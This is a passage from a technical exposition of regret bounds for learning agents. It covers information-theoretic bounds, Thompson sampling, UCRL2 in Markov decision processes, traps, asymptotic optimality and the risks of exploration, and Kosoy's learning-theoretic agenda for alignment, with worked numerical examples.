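The upper bound uses a second benchmark that is given only $\tilde\chi$. The full benchmark beats it by at most $\epsilon$ per step. By the argument above, the second benchmark's total advantage over the agent equals the information that the labels provide about $\tilde\chi$. This is at most $\mathbb{I}(\chi;\tilde\chi)$, because the labels depend on $\tilde\chi$ only through $\chi$.

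The lower bound comes from treating the agent's data as an approximation of the target. If the agent's regret has fallen below $\epsilon$, the labels it has seen are enough to predict within $\epsilon$. These labels must therefore contain at least $\mathbb{H}_\epsilon(\chi)$ nats of information about the target, and the agent has incurred one nat of loss for each nat of information.

### The logit example

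Kumar and colleagues apply this to a coin whose bias depends on a hidden number $\theta$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, through

$$p = \frac{e^\theta}{1+e^\theta}.$$

A value of $\theta = 0$ gives a fair coin, $\theta = 1$ gives a bias of 0.73, and $\theta = -2$ gives 0.12. To approximate $\theta$, add independent normal noise with variance $\epsilon$. The noisy copy carries $\tfrac12 \ln(1 + 1/\epsilon)$ nats about $\theta$, and predictions based on it lose at most $\epsilon$ nats per toss. With $\epsilon = 1/(2T)$, the upper bound becomes

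$$\text{per-step regret}(T) \le \frac{\ln(1+2T) + 1}{2T}.$$

This is about 0.032 nats at $T = 100$ and 0.0043 at $T = 1{,}000$. For comparison, an agent that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has a log loss of 0.69 nats per toss. The bound on total regret rises only from 3.2 to 4.3 nats between toss 100 and toss 1,000, because each further digit of $\theta$ matters less for prediction and takes longer to learn.

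A tighter bound is available. The noisy copy adds at most $\epsilon/8$ to the loss per toss, because the log loss has little curvature in $\theta$. With $\epsilon = 4/T$, this lowers the bound at $T = 100$ to 0.021.

This agent has zero regret from the start when the target is empty. If the target contains every observation, past and future, the agent's regret never vanishes, because a benchmark with that information has no loss and that regret is then the agent's entire log loss.

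To find the limit of this regret, suppose the agent has effectively learned $\theta$. The next toss lands heads with probability $p$ and costs the agent $-\ln p$, or it lands tails with probability $1-p$ and costs $-\ln(1-p)$. Averaging over both the toss and $\theta$ gives the mean entropy of a label,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right] \approx 0.60 \text{ nats}.$$

The 2023 version of the monograph gives a different limit, $\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+e^{-\theta})]$, which is about 0.81. This can't be right, because an agent that answers 1/2 every time has a loss of only 0.69. The expression is the average of $-\ln p$, which would be the agent's loss if every toss landed heads.

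### A bound that is true and useless

Kumar and colleagues consider a "cosmic" target that describes the entire universe, which an analyst might hope to use to avoid choosing a narrower one. They cite an estimate by Lloyd (2002) that the description takes at most $10^{120}$ bits. Since the target's entropy is finite, the first bound applies, and an agent that retains everything it observes about the target has vanishing regret, even against a benchmark that can predict every coin toss perfectly.

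But an agent that had made a billion predictions per second since the Big Bang would have made about $4 \times 10^{26}$ predictions, and the theorem would limit its regret to about $2 \times 10^{93}$ bits per prediction. Always answering 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit per prediction, so the bound only becomes informative after $10^{120}$ predictions.

The cosmic target lacks one of the three properties, because an agent cannot learn enough about it in reasonable time. A much smaller quantity may have all three. If some statistic $\theta$ of the universe predicts the tosses so well that nobody could detect the difference within any realistic period, the analyst can use $\theta$ as the target and recover the logit bound. Treating $\theta$ as continuous, with infinite entropy, is then a convenient idealisation of a quantity with a very large but finite number of possible values.

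### When actions determine what the agent sees

A forecaster sees every label, whatever it predicts, but an agent that tosses one of two coins sees only that coin's result, so it can lose reward without learning much. Suppose the coins have biases of 0.50 and 0.52. Each toss of the worse coin loses 0.02 heads on average and provides only about 0.0008 nats of evidence for distinguishing the two biases. Accumulating one nat takes about 1,250 such tosses, losing 25 heads. If the biases are 0.5 and 0.7, it takes about 11 tosses, losing about 2 heads.

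The evidence shrinks with the square of the difference between the coins, while the loss per toss shrinks only in proportion to it. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, use this relationship to derive a general bound for Thompson sampling, an old and simple rule for choosing actions. At each step the agent draws a bias for each coin from the posterior and tosses the coin with the larger draw, so it tosses each coin with exactly the posterior probability that this coin is the better one. If coin 1 has landed heads twice in three tosses and coin 2 is untossed, the agent picks coin 2 with probability 2/5.

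Their learning target is the identity of the best action, $A^*$. For each step they define the information ratio

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret at step } t)^2}{\text{information gained about } A^* \text{ at step } t},$$

where both quantities are computed from the agent's posterior. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly a cost per bit of information. If it never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, then the regret at each step is at most the square root of $\bar\Gamma$ times the information gained. The agent can gain at most $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$ in total, by the same chain rule as before, and total regret is largest when the gains are spread evenly over the steps. Hence

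$$\text{total regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma \, \mathbb{H}(A^*) \, T}.$$

The last step is to bound the ratio. Thompson sampling's expected loss on a toss can be large only if the likely results depend strongly on which coin is better, and then the toss is also informative. Pinsker's inequality makes this precise. If two distributions of a reward between 0 and 1 have means that differ by $d$, their KL divergence is at least $2d^2$. Russo and Van Roy deduce that the ratio is at most half the number of actions.

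When an agent chooses between two coins with uniform priors, its first toss has an expected loss of $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$. A coin lands heads with probability 2/3 if it is the better one and 1/3 if it is the worse one, so the toss provides 0.057 nats of information about which coin is better. The ratio is therefore $(1/6)^2/0.057 \approx 0.49$, below the limit of 1 for two actions.

Over 10,000 tosses, with $\mathbb{H}(A^*) = \ln 2$, the bound is

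$$\sqrt{1 \times \ln 2 \times 10{,}000} \approx 83 \text{ heads}.$$

An agent that always tosses coin 1 loses about 1,667 heads on average over the same period. The bound for Thompson sampling is 0.0083 heads per toss, and halving it takes four times as many tosses.

Knowing more at the start lowers the bound. If the prior gives coin 1 a 99% chance of being better, the entropy falls to 0.056 nats and the bound to about 24 heads. The bound also falls if the agent observes more at each step. If it could see both coins land every time, the ratio would be at most 1/2, and the bound for the original problem would fall from 83 heads to 59.

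Trying one action can also provide information about others. Russo and Van Roy consider actions with $d$ known features, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. The ratio is then at most $d/2$, however many actions there are. With 1,000 actions and 10 features, this reduces the bound on regret by a factor of ten. When there are very many actions, identifying the best one can take a lot of information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) uses an argument similar to those in rate-distortion theory to show that an approximate version of the unknown parameter is enough for low regret when the rewards of different actions are correlated.

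Russo and Van Roy report that for any number of actions and steps, there is a prior under which every algorithm loses at least $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$ on average, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. A guarantee that covers all priors therefore cannot grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. For two coins and 10,000 tosses, the lower bound is about 7 heads, far below the upper bound of 83. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound for a particular prior, such as the uniform one. According to the literature review in *A Bit Better?* (2021), later work tightened the upper bound by running the same analysis with a different measure of information.

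### When actions determine where the agent ends up

Tossing the wrong coin loses at most one head, and the learner can still choose either coin next time. In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which state comes next, so a mistake can reduce reward for many steps. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss with the diameter $D$. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages.

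Suppose a robot works in two rooms with a heavy door between them. From the left room, each push on the door gets the robot through with probability 0.1, so the trip takes 10 steps on average. From the right room, the probability is 0.5 and the trip takes 2 steps on average. The diameter is the larger of these two averages, 10 steps.

The diameter limits how much better off the robot can be in one room than in the other. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting in the better room adds at most $D$ units of total reward, because a robot in the worse room could go to the better one, missing at most $D$ units on average, and then behave as if it had started there. The diameter also limits the effect of errors in the robot's model. If the robot overestimates its chance of reaching the better room by 0.01, it overestimates the value of that step by at most $0.01D$.

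If the door locks behind the robot, there may be no way back, in which case the diameter is infinite. A benchmark policy chosen with knowledge of the lock can stay in the better room. An agent that tries the door to find out what happens may lose a fixed amount of reward on every later step, so traps like this can rule out vanishing regret.

An agent also cannot tell whether a state is unreachable or just takes a very long time to reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives a family of environments in which the best average reward is 1 whenever the diameter is finite, however large, but only 1/2 when it is infinite. An agent that stops looking for the state too soon does badly in some of the environments with finite diameter. The paper concludes that if the diameter is infinite, an efficient learner without prior knowledge can't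 have total regret that grows only logarithmically.

For finite diameters, Jaksch and colleagues analyse the UCRL2 algorithm. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the counts to define a set of environments consistent with the data. From this set it picks an environment whose highest achievable average reward is close to the best in the set, computes a near-optimal policy for it and follows that policy. It computes a new policy once the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled since the last change. In an environment with 10 states and 10 actions, this happens at most about 1,630 times in a million steps.

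The agent's optimism drives exploration. If the environment is as good as the agent assumes, the policy performs well. If it isn't, the results contradict the assumption, and the agent can rule out some of the environments it considered plausible.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

$$34 \, D S \sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)}$$

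with probability at least $1-\delta$. The benchmark earns the best long-run average reward on every step. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ in which its expected regret is at least

$$0.015 \sqrt{D S A T},$$

provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D$ is at least $20 \log_A S$ and $T$ is at least $DSA$.

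The two bounds are far apart in practice. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the lower bound is about 670 units of reward. With $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound is 88 million, although regret can't exceed one million over that many steps. The upper bound falls below one unit per step only after about 12 billion steps. It shows how regret grows with $T$ and that regret per step vanishes in every environment with a finite diameter, but it doesn't predict the regret of UCRL2 in a particular case.

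Ignoring constants and logarithms, the original upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, and later work narrowed this gap. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduces the factor to the square root of the largest number of states that can follow any one action, by using confidence intervals that narrow when the observed outcomes vary little. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) claim to remove the factor entirely with a related algorithm, UCRL-V, in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*.

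### Average guarantees and guarantees for every environment

The 83 heads are an average over both the prior and the tosses, so Thompson sampling could lose more for a particular pair of biases. Since its expected regret is never negative, at most a tenth of the prior's probability can belong to pairs on which it loses more than 830 heads on average, though the bound doesn't show which pairs those are.

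The difference can be large when the prior is confident. Suppose coin 1 is known to have a bias of 0.6, and the prior gives coin 2 a bias of 0.5 with probability 0.999 and 0.9 with probability 0.001. The average bound over 10,000 tosses is about 9 heads. But if coin 2 has a bias of 0.9, Thompson sampling takes 1,000 tosses on average to try that coin, and loses about 300 heads in the meantime.

A bad prior does less harm when the task is only to predict. If a forecaster averages over a list of candidate environments, as Hutter's mixture does, and candidate $\nu$ has prior weight $w_\nu$, then the average gives every sequence at least $w_\nu$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the forecaster's total log loss is at most $\ln(1/w_\nu)$ above that of someone who predicts with $\nu$. This holds for every sequence and every candidate with positive weight, and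 averaging it over the prior gives back the entropy bound. A forecaster who started with the prior above and watched coin 2 would lose at most $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ extra nats if the bias turned out to be 0.9. The tosses would correct the forecaster's mistaken confidence, whereas an agent that has to choose a coin gets no evidence about coin 2 until it tries it.

An algorithm that uses a prior can still have a worst-case guarantee. Russo and Van Roy cite a proof by Agrawal and Goyal that Thompson sampling with independent uniform priors has regret of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T\ln T}$ for every set of coin biases. The guarantee therefore doesn't require anyone to believe the uniform prior.

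UCRL2 uses no prior. Its bound holds for every environment with the given numbers of states and actions and a finite diameter, and the agent doesn't need to know the diameter. But the analyst has to assume that the true environment has this form, and unlike a Bayesian bound, the UCRL2 bound can't use a prior that makes some environments unlikely.

For a single fixed environment, regret can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Jaksch and colleagues show that the expected regret of UCRL2 eventually grows at most in proportion to $D^2S^2A\ln(T)/g$, where $g$ is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best. The coefficient of a logarithmic lower bound also depends on the environment. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, this coefficient is at most $16ZD^3/g^2$, where $Z$ is the number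 of state-action pairs. These results are consistent with the $\sqrt{DSAT}$ lower bound because that bound allows a different environment for each $T$. The hardest environments for a long horizon are those where two policies are so nearly equal that the agent needs most of the time to tell them apart.

### What low regret implies about the agent

The theorems above derive limits on an agent's regret from the information it has. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from regret instead and argues that if an agent has low regret across a suitable family of tasks, its choices must reflect accurate predictions about the environment.

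Each task is a bet about a state $s$, an action $a$ and a possible next state $s'$. The agent first bets on whether more than $k$ of its next $n$ attempts at action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to $s'$. It then has to make the $n$ attempts, and it succeeds if the bet was right. Regret here is the proportional shortfall in a policy's probability of success compared with the best policy for that task. The policy is fixed and takes the task as an input, so this regret does not measure the losses of an agent that is still learning.

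Suppose the true transition probability is 0.7 and $n = 100$. A perfect agent bets on "more than $k$" for every $k$ from 0 to 69, and against it from 70 on. An outsider who offers all 101 bets can estimate the probability from the point where the agent switches. Nayebi adds up the probabilities with which the agent bets on "more than $k$", subtracts 1/2 and divides by $n$, which gives 0.695 here.

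An imperfect agent still reveals the probabilities approximately. If the average regret over all such tasks is $\bar\delta$, the average error of the estimates is at most

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n} + 1.5\,\bar\delta$$

plus a term of order $1/n$. (The constants come from a parameter in the theorem that separates clear bets from near coin flips, here set to 1/4.) With 10,000 attempts per task and an average regret of 1%, this is about 0.03. The proof works because a wrong answer is expensive when one side of a bet is much likelier to win. If an event has probability 0.75 and the agent's regret is 1%, it can put at most a 1.5% chance on the wrong side.

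The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that transition probabilities stay fixed over time and depend to some extent on the agent's actions. Unlike some earlier results, it does not require the agent to be optimal, deterministic or good at every task.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. These agents bet on whether a sequence of actions will produce a given kind of observation. Low regret implies that the agent usually picks the right side of bets that are not close. It doesn't determine the probabilities, because an agent makes the same bet whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. To recover the probabilities, the outsider has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

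A related theorem concerns memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the best bets after them are opposite, and each wins at least 75% of the time. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet the same way, so it will often be wrong after one of them. If such conflicts make up 30% of the pairs of histories and bets on which the agent is tested, its average regret is at least 10%.

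These theorems show that the agent acts on accurate predictions, but they don't locate a separate world model inside it, because the estimates come from the agent's choices. The results also depend on the tasks. An agent that only has to find the better of two coins can succeed without knowing either bias precisely, and Nayebi notes that tasks with a single attempt don't require accurate modelling either. Even perfect performance on the bets doesn't, in general, reveal what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. The theorem for fully visible states, like UCRL2, also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, since otherwise it might be unable to reach $s$ to make its attempts.

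## Traps and optimal agents that stop exploring

An agent that cannot undo its actions may have positive regret forever, even if it is optimal under its prior, remembers everything and faces rules that never change. Regret can also last forever when every mistake is reversible, because discounting can lead an agent to stop exploring before it has found the best option.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, and its first press determines all later rewards. In environment 1, button A leads to a reward of 1 at every step and button B to a reward of 0. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent considers the two environments equally likely.

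If it presses A with probability $a$, it earns $a$ per step on average in environment 1 and $1-a$ in environment 2. Under the prior, its expected reward per step is

$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 (1-a) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $a$ is. A benchmark that knows the environment earns 1, so every policy has a regret of 1/2 per step. Worst-case analysis gives the same number, because the larger of the two regrets, $1-a$ and $a$, is never below 1/2.

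The agent learns from its first reward which environment it is in, and that one bit is all there is to learn. In a bandit problem, it could use this bit to choose better next time, which is why Russo and Van Roy could bound regret by the information still to be gained. Here, an agent that pressed the wrong button loses a unit of reward at every later step and learns nothing more, so no finite information ratio can bound its regret.

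In the known description, the same agent has no regret. Averaging over the prior gives a single rule under which either button leads to good rewards with probability 1/2, so both presses are optimal among policies that act on the history alone. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), points out that whether an action is a trap therefore depends on how the analyst divides the uncertainty between the prior and the environment. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is good, there is only one environment, and neither button is a trap in it.

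### Learnable classes

A class of environments is learnable if a single policy has vanishing regret in every member. The class containing only environment 1 is learnable, because the policy "press A" has no regret there. The class containing only environment 2 is also learnable, but the class containing both is not. We therefore cannot determine whether a class is learnable by checking each environment separately.

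Kosoy used this point against a critic who argued that ruling out traps would rule out every world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since such a world never returns from high entropy to low. She replied that her condition excludes no particular environment. A decline that no policy can avoid also adds nothing to regret, because it lowers the benchmark's reward as much as the agent's.

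Some classes with traps are learnable. Suppose the agent can use one step, for a reward of 0, to read a label that names the good button. It then presses that button and loses one unit of reward in total, so its regret per step is about $1/T$.

An unreliable label makes the definition harder to apply. If each reading is independently right 90% of the time, the agent can keep reading until one answer leads by a chosen margin. A lead of three takes about four readings and leaves a 1 in 730 chance of pressing the wrong button. For an agent that will run for a million steps, the best margin is seven, with an expected loss of about nine units. But no single policy has vanishing regret over an unlimited run, because the agent must press at some point, and any remaining chance of error then causes a permanent expected loss per step.

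Kosoy's definition avoids this difficulty by allowing a different policy $\pi_\gamma$ for each discount factor $\gamma$. If $U_\gamma$ is discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a class is learnable in her sense when

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\left(\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}[U_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi_\gamma}[U_\gamma]\right) = 0$$

for every environment $\nu$ in the class. The class with the unreliable label meets this condition, because a more patient agent can read for longer before it presses. The class without a label still fails.

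### Self-optimising policies

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best achievable value in every environment in the class. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then the policy that is optimal under a mixture of the class's environments is also self-optimising. The result requires the class to be finite or countable, the true environment $\mu$ to belong to it with positive weight, and rewards to be bounded.

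The proof takes one line. Let $\Delta_\nu(\pi)$ be the per-step shortfall of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The Bayesian policy $\pi^\xi$ maximises average reward under the weights $w_\nu$, so it also minimises the average shortfall. For any rival $\tilde\pi$,

$$w_\mu \Delta_\mu(\pi^\xi) \le \sum_\nu w_\nu \Delta_\nu(\pi^\xi) \le \sum_\nu w_\nu \Delta_\nu(\tilde\pi).$$

If the rival is self-optimising, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the Bayesian's shortfall in $\mu$. For example, if the rival's average shortfall is 0.0001 and $\mu$ has a weight of 1/100, the Bayesian's shortfall in $\mu$ is at most 0.01. In the two-button example, no rival gets the right-hand side below 1/2, so the inequality only implies a shortfall of at most 1, which is true of any policy.

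Hutter's main example of a suitable class is ergodic Markov decision processes, which he defines as those where some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The proof needs only a simple policy to compare with the Bayesian one. Out of $m$ steps, this simple policy acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. Over a million steps, it explores for 10,000, or 1% of the time, and the loss from its estimation errors is of the same order. For a finite class, the Bayesian policy's per-step shortfall therefore shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$.

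In this version of the theorem, the designer chooses $m$ in advance and the policy depends on it. To avoid a fixed horizon, Hutter gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$ and counts only future rewards. His result for ergodic processes then requires the ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ to approach 1. The weights $1/k^2$ satisfy this condition. At step $k$, about half of the remaining weight lies beyond step $2k$, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Geometric discounting does not satisfy the condition. With $\gamma = 0.9$, more than half of the remaining weight always falls within the next seven steps.

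Hutter also proves, without any condition on the class, that the Bayesian policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak property when traps are possible. In the two-button example, pressing A, pressing B and choosing at random are all Pareto-optimal. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, because whenever two policies differ, some environment rewards the choice that one makes and punishes the choice that the other makes.

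### Judging an agent from where it is now

Since the class of all computable environments includes the two buttons, no policy is self-optimising for it. Tor Lattimore and Hutter therefore proposed a more lenient standard in 2011, which compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from the current history onwards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, state it as follows. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ be the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ be the highest such value. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

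$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of this difference goes to zero.

By either standard, an agent that pressed the wrong button is doing as well as possible, since it can no longer earn more than 0. In a bandit problem, the strong version requires the agent's chance of choosing the best arm to approach 1. An agent that tries another arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies only the weak version, because it does this less and less often but never stops.

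Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Thompson sampling achieves weak asymptotic optimality if the agent draws whole environments instead of coin biases and follows the optimal policy for each one over a long interval. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality by exploring at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more. The proof requires a bounded horizon, and the paper leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly asymptotically optimal.

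Cohen and colleagues explain why simpler exploration is not enough. Suppose an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and a hidden opportunity is available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its whole life, the agent explores at those steps an expected $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$ time, and it has a 29% chance of never exploring at any of them.

### The danger of trying everything

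An agent that meets either standard has to keep testing possibilities for which it has no evidence, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this is dangerous. Suppose the agent has tried a sequence of actions $n$ times in some kind of situation. Some computable environment has behaved exactly like the true one so far, but would give maximal reward forever after one more attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt would do worse than optimal in that environment, so it can't be strongly asymptotically optimal. Since this holds for every $n$, the agent must try the sequence infinitely often if the situation keeps recurring.

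The argument assumes that the agent's future value does not approach the maximum in the true environment, an assumption called "No Heaven". An agent that already expected almost maximal reward would have little to gain from another attempt.

Suppose one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least $\epsilon$. The chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.00004 after 1,000 attempts. By the theorem, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is either destroyed or eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. The second outcome is called incapacitation, on the grounds that an agent acting in the real world could lose all such opportunities only by losing most of its abilities. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent that survives may keep getting these opportunities,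 but they must stop making up a fixed positive share of its time.

The theorem gives no timescale, so it is better read as an objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal than as a forecast of when an agent will come to harm. If an agent made its attempts at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, the thousandth would come at step $10^{999}$. One of the theorem's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. Because he never tried, he could never rule out that he was missing something.

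Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a human. Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's policy, and it hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. If both priors have finite entropy and include the truth, and the agent's horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This is a lower standard than asymptotic optimality, since an agent can meet it by matching a mediocre mentor. The approach also makes safe exploration depend on the choice of mentor.

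### Priors that prevent exploration

AIXI, Hutter's agent that plans with a mixture of computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop. But whether it is reasonable depends on the prior. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language.

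Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much AIXI's behavior can depend on the choice of prior. For any computable policy that is expected to earn more than some small amount, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as its expected future reward stays above that amount. This prior still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, but it puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever.

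Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step by staying in its room. Its prior gives a 95% chance that leaving earns 0 per step forever, and a 5% chance that it earns 1 per step forever. Leaving is worth 0.05 per step on average, so the robot stays. It can't tell which is true from inside the room, so its probabilities never change. If leaving would have earned 1 per step, the robot loses 0.9 per step forever.

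Unlike in the two-button example, a single policy would have done well here if the designer had known the corridor was safe and left the bad environments out of the class. The robot is optimal under its prior, but that is little reassurance if nothing justifies the prior.

### Giving up on a better coin

Regret can last even in an environment without traps. Suppose an agent that maximises only its next reward can either take a safe option that always pays 0.45 or toss a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. It can switch between the two at any time.

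It starts by tossing the coin, because 1/2 is more than 0.45. If the coin lands tails, the estimated chance of heads falls to 1/3 and the agent takes the safe option. That option reveals nothing about the coin, so the estimate stays at 1/3 and the agent never tosses again. The probability that the coin is better than the safe option and still lands tails on the first toss is

$$\int_{0.45}^1 (1-p)\,dp = \frac{0.55^2}{2} \approx 0.15.$$

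Averaged over the prior, this reduces the agent's long-run reward by about 0.028 per step. The total loss is somewhat higher because the agent can also abandon a good coin later, for example after one head followed by two tails.

A more patient agent is less likely to abandon a coin that is better than the safe option. With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent tosses again after a first tail, because a head would make the coin attractive for many later steps. It stops after two tails in a row. The probability that the coin is better than the safe option and lands tails on its first two tosses is $0.55^3/3 \approx 0.055$, again counting only coins that the agent abandons at the start.

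However patient the agent is, a long enough run of tails makes it stop. After $n$ tails and no heads, another toss costs $0.45 - \frac{1}{n+2}$ on average. Even if that toss revealed the bias exactly, the expected gain on all later steps would be only

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{0.55^{\,n+2}}{n+2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 5$, the gain is at most 0.22 and the loss is 0.31, so the agent gives up after at most five tails. At least 0.5% of the time, it gives up on a coin that is better than the safe option. The designer can make this probability arbitrarily small by raising $\gamma$ towards 1, but it is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1.

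### Gittins indices

John Gittins found a way to calculate the optimal balance between exploration and immediate reward. The Gittins index of a coin is the fixed payment per step that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and tossing the coin now, with the option to switch to the payment later. For an untossed coin with a uniform prior, the index is 0.5 if the agent considers only the next reward, about 0.70 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.87 if $\gamma = 0.99$. The excess over 0.5 is the value of what the agent may learn.

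When an agent chooses among several independent coins under geometric discounting, the optimal policy always tosses the coin with the highest index. Each index depends only on that coin's own record, so the agent can calculate the indices separately instead of planning over all combinations of records. A coin's index stays fixed while the agent tosses another coin. If the other coin's index never drops below that fixed value, the agent never returns to the first coin, even if the first coin is better.

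Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 with a model of a shopkeeper who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each of two prices. The shopkeeper maximises expected discounted profit, and with positive probability ends up charging the less profitable price forever.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the evidence becomes more discouraging over time. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, with a 50% prior chance that it never starts to give 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the uncertain action is worth trying at the first step, when there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1. A policy that tries it once, and continues only if the reward is 1, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But if the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that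 it will never give 1 is at least 102/103. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.456, so the agent chooses the certain 1/2. If the other action starts to give 1 at step 1,000, the agent loses 1/2 per step from then on.

These agents maximise discounted reward, and by that standard they act optimally. The rewards they give up are too distant or too unlikely to change which policy is best. Their regret is positive because the analyst's benchmark weighs all steps equally. A designer who cares about the long run can use a policy with vanishing regret for the coins, such as Thompson sampling, but no policy or discount factor guarantees vanishing regret with the two buttons.

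### Restricting the environments or lowering the standard

In 2018 Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents for use in alignment. She wants the theory to guarantee good performance in every environment in a broad class. Since the class of all computable environments is not learnable, she concludes that the theory needs an assumption about the world. One candidate is that the world is favourable enough for an agent to learn about most dangers before it meets them.

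A critic in the discussion that followed used the two buttons to argue for the opposite response. The critic argued that neither environment seems absurd enough to exclude, so the theory should drop asymptotic optimality and ask only that an agent act well under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. The critic also pointed out that people avoided a nuclear war by thinking about it, and that an agent that had to test its hypotheses would be unsafe. A posterior sampling agent that gave a 5% chance to a hypothesis under which nuclear war is beneficial would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it drew a new hypothesis.

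Kosoy agreed that an agent should rely on existing knowledge to avoid a war, and said that the task is to characterise the environments in which an agent can acquire such knowledge in time. She also distinguished her standard from Lattimore and Hutter's, which lets time go to infinity and ignores any losses along the way. Hers lets the discount factor approach 1 and counts losses from early mistakes.

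She objected to the critic's proposal, arguing that a Bayesian agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world. If the agent thinks it plausible that raising its left arm leads to disaster, it never raises the arm and never learns whether that is true. She calls this "Bayesian paranoia", and Leike and Hutter's construction shows how severe it can be. She added that a definition of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world, which an average over imaginary worlds doesn't do. The critic answered that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, but accepted that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works.

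Acting well under the prior can also be computationally hard. Finding a policy that is close to Bayes-optimal is tractable for some learnable classes, but Kosoy notes that with traps it is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

The critic is right that a regret bound gives no protection in an environment outside its class, and the theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows why an agent designed for such a bound could be reckless there. But a designer who gives up guarantees for each environment needs a similar kind of assumption, because they have to defend a particular prior instead. A poor prior can produce an agent like the robot that never leaves its room.

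### Kosoy's proposals for traps

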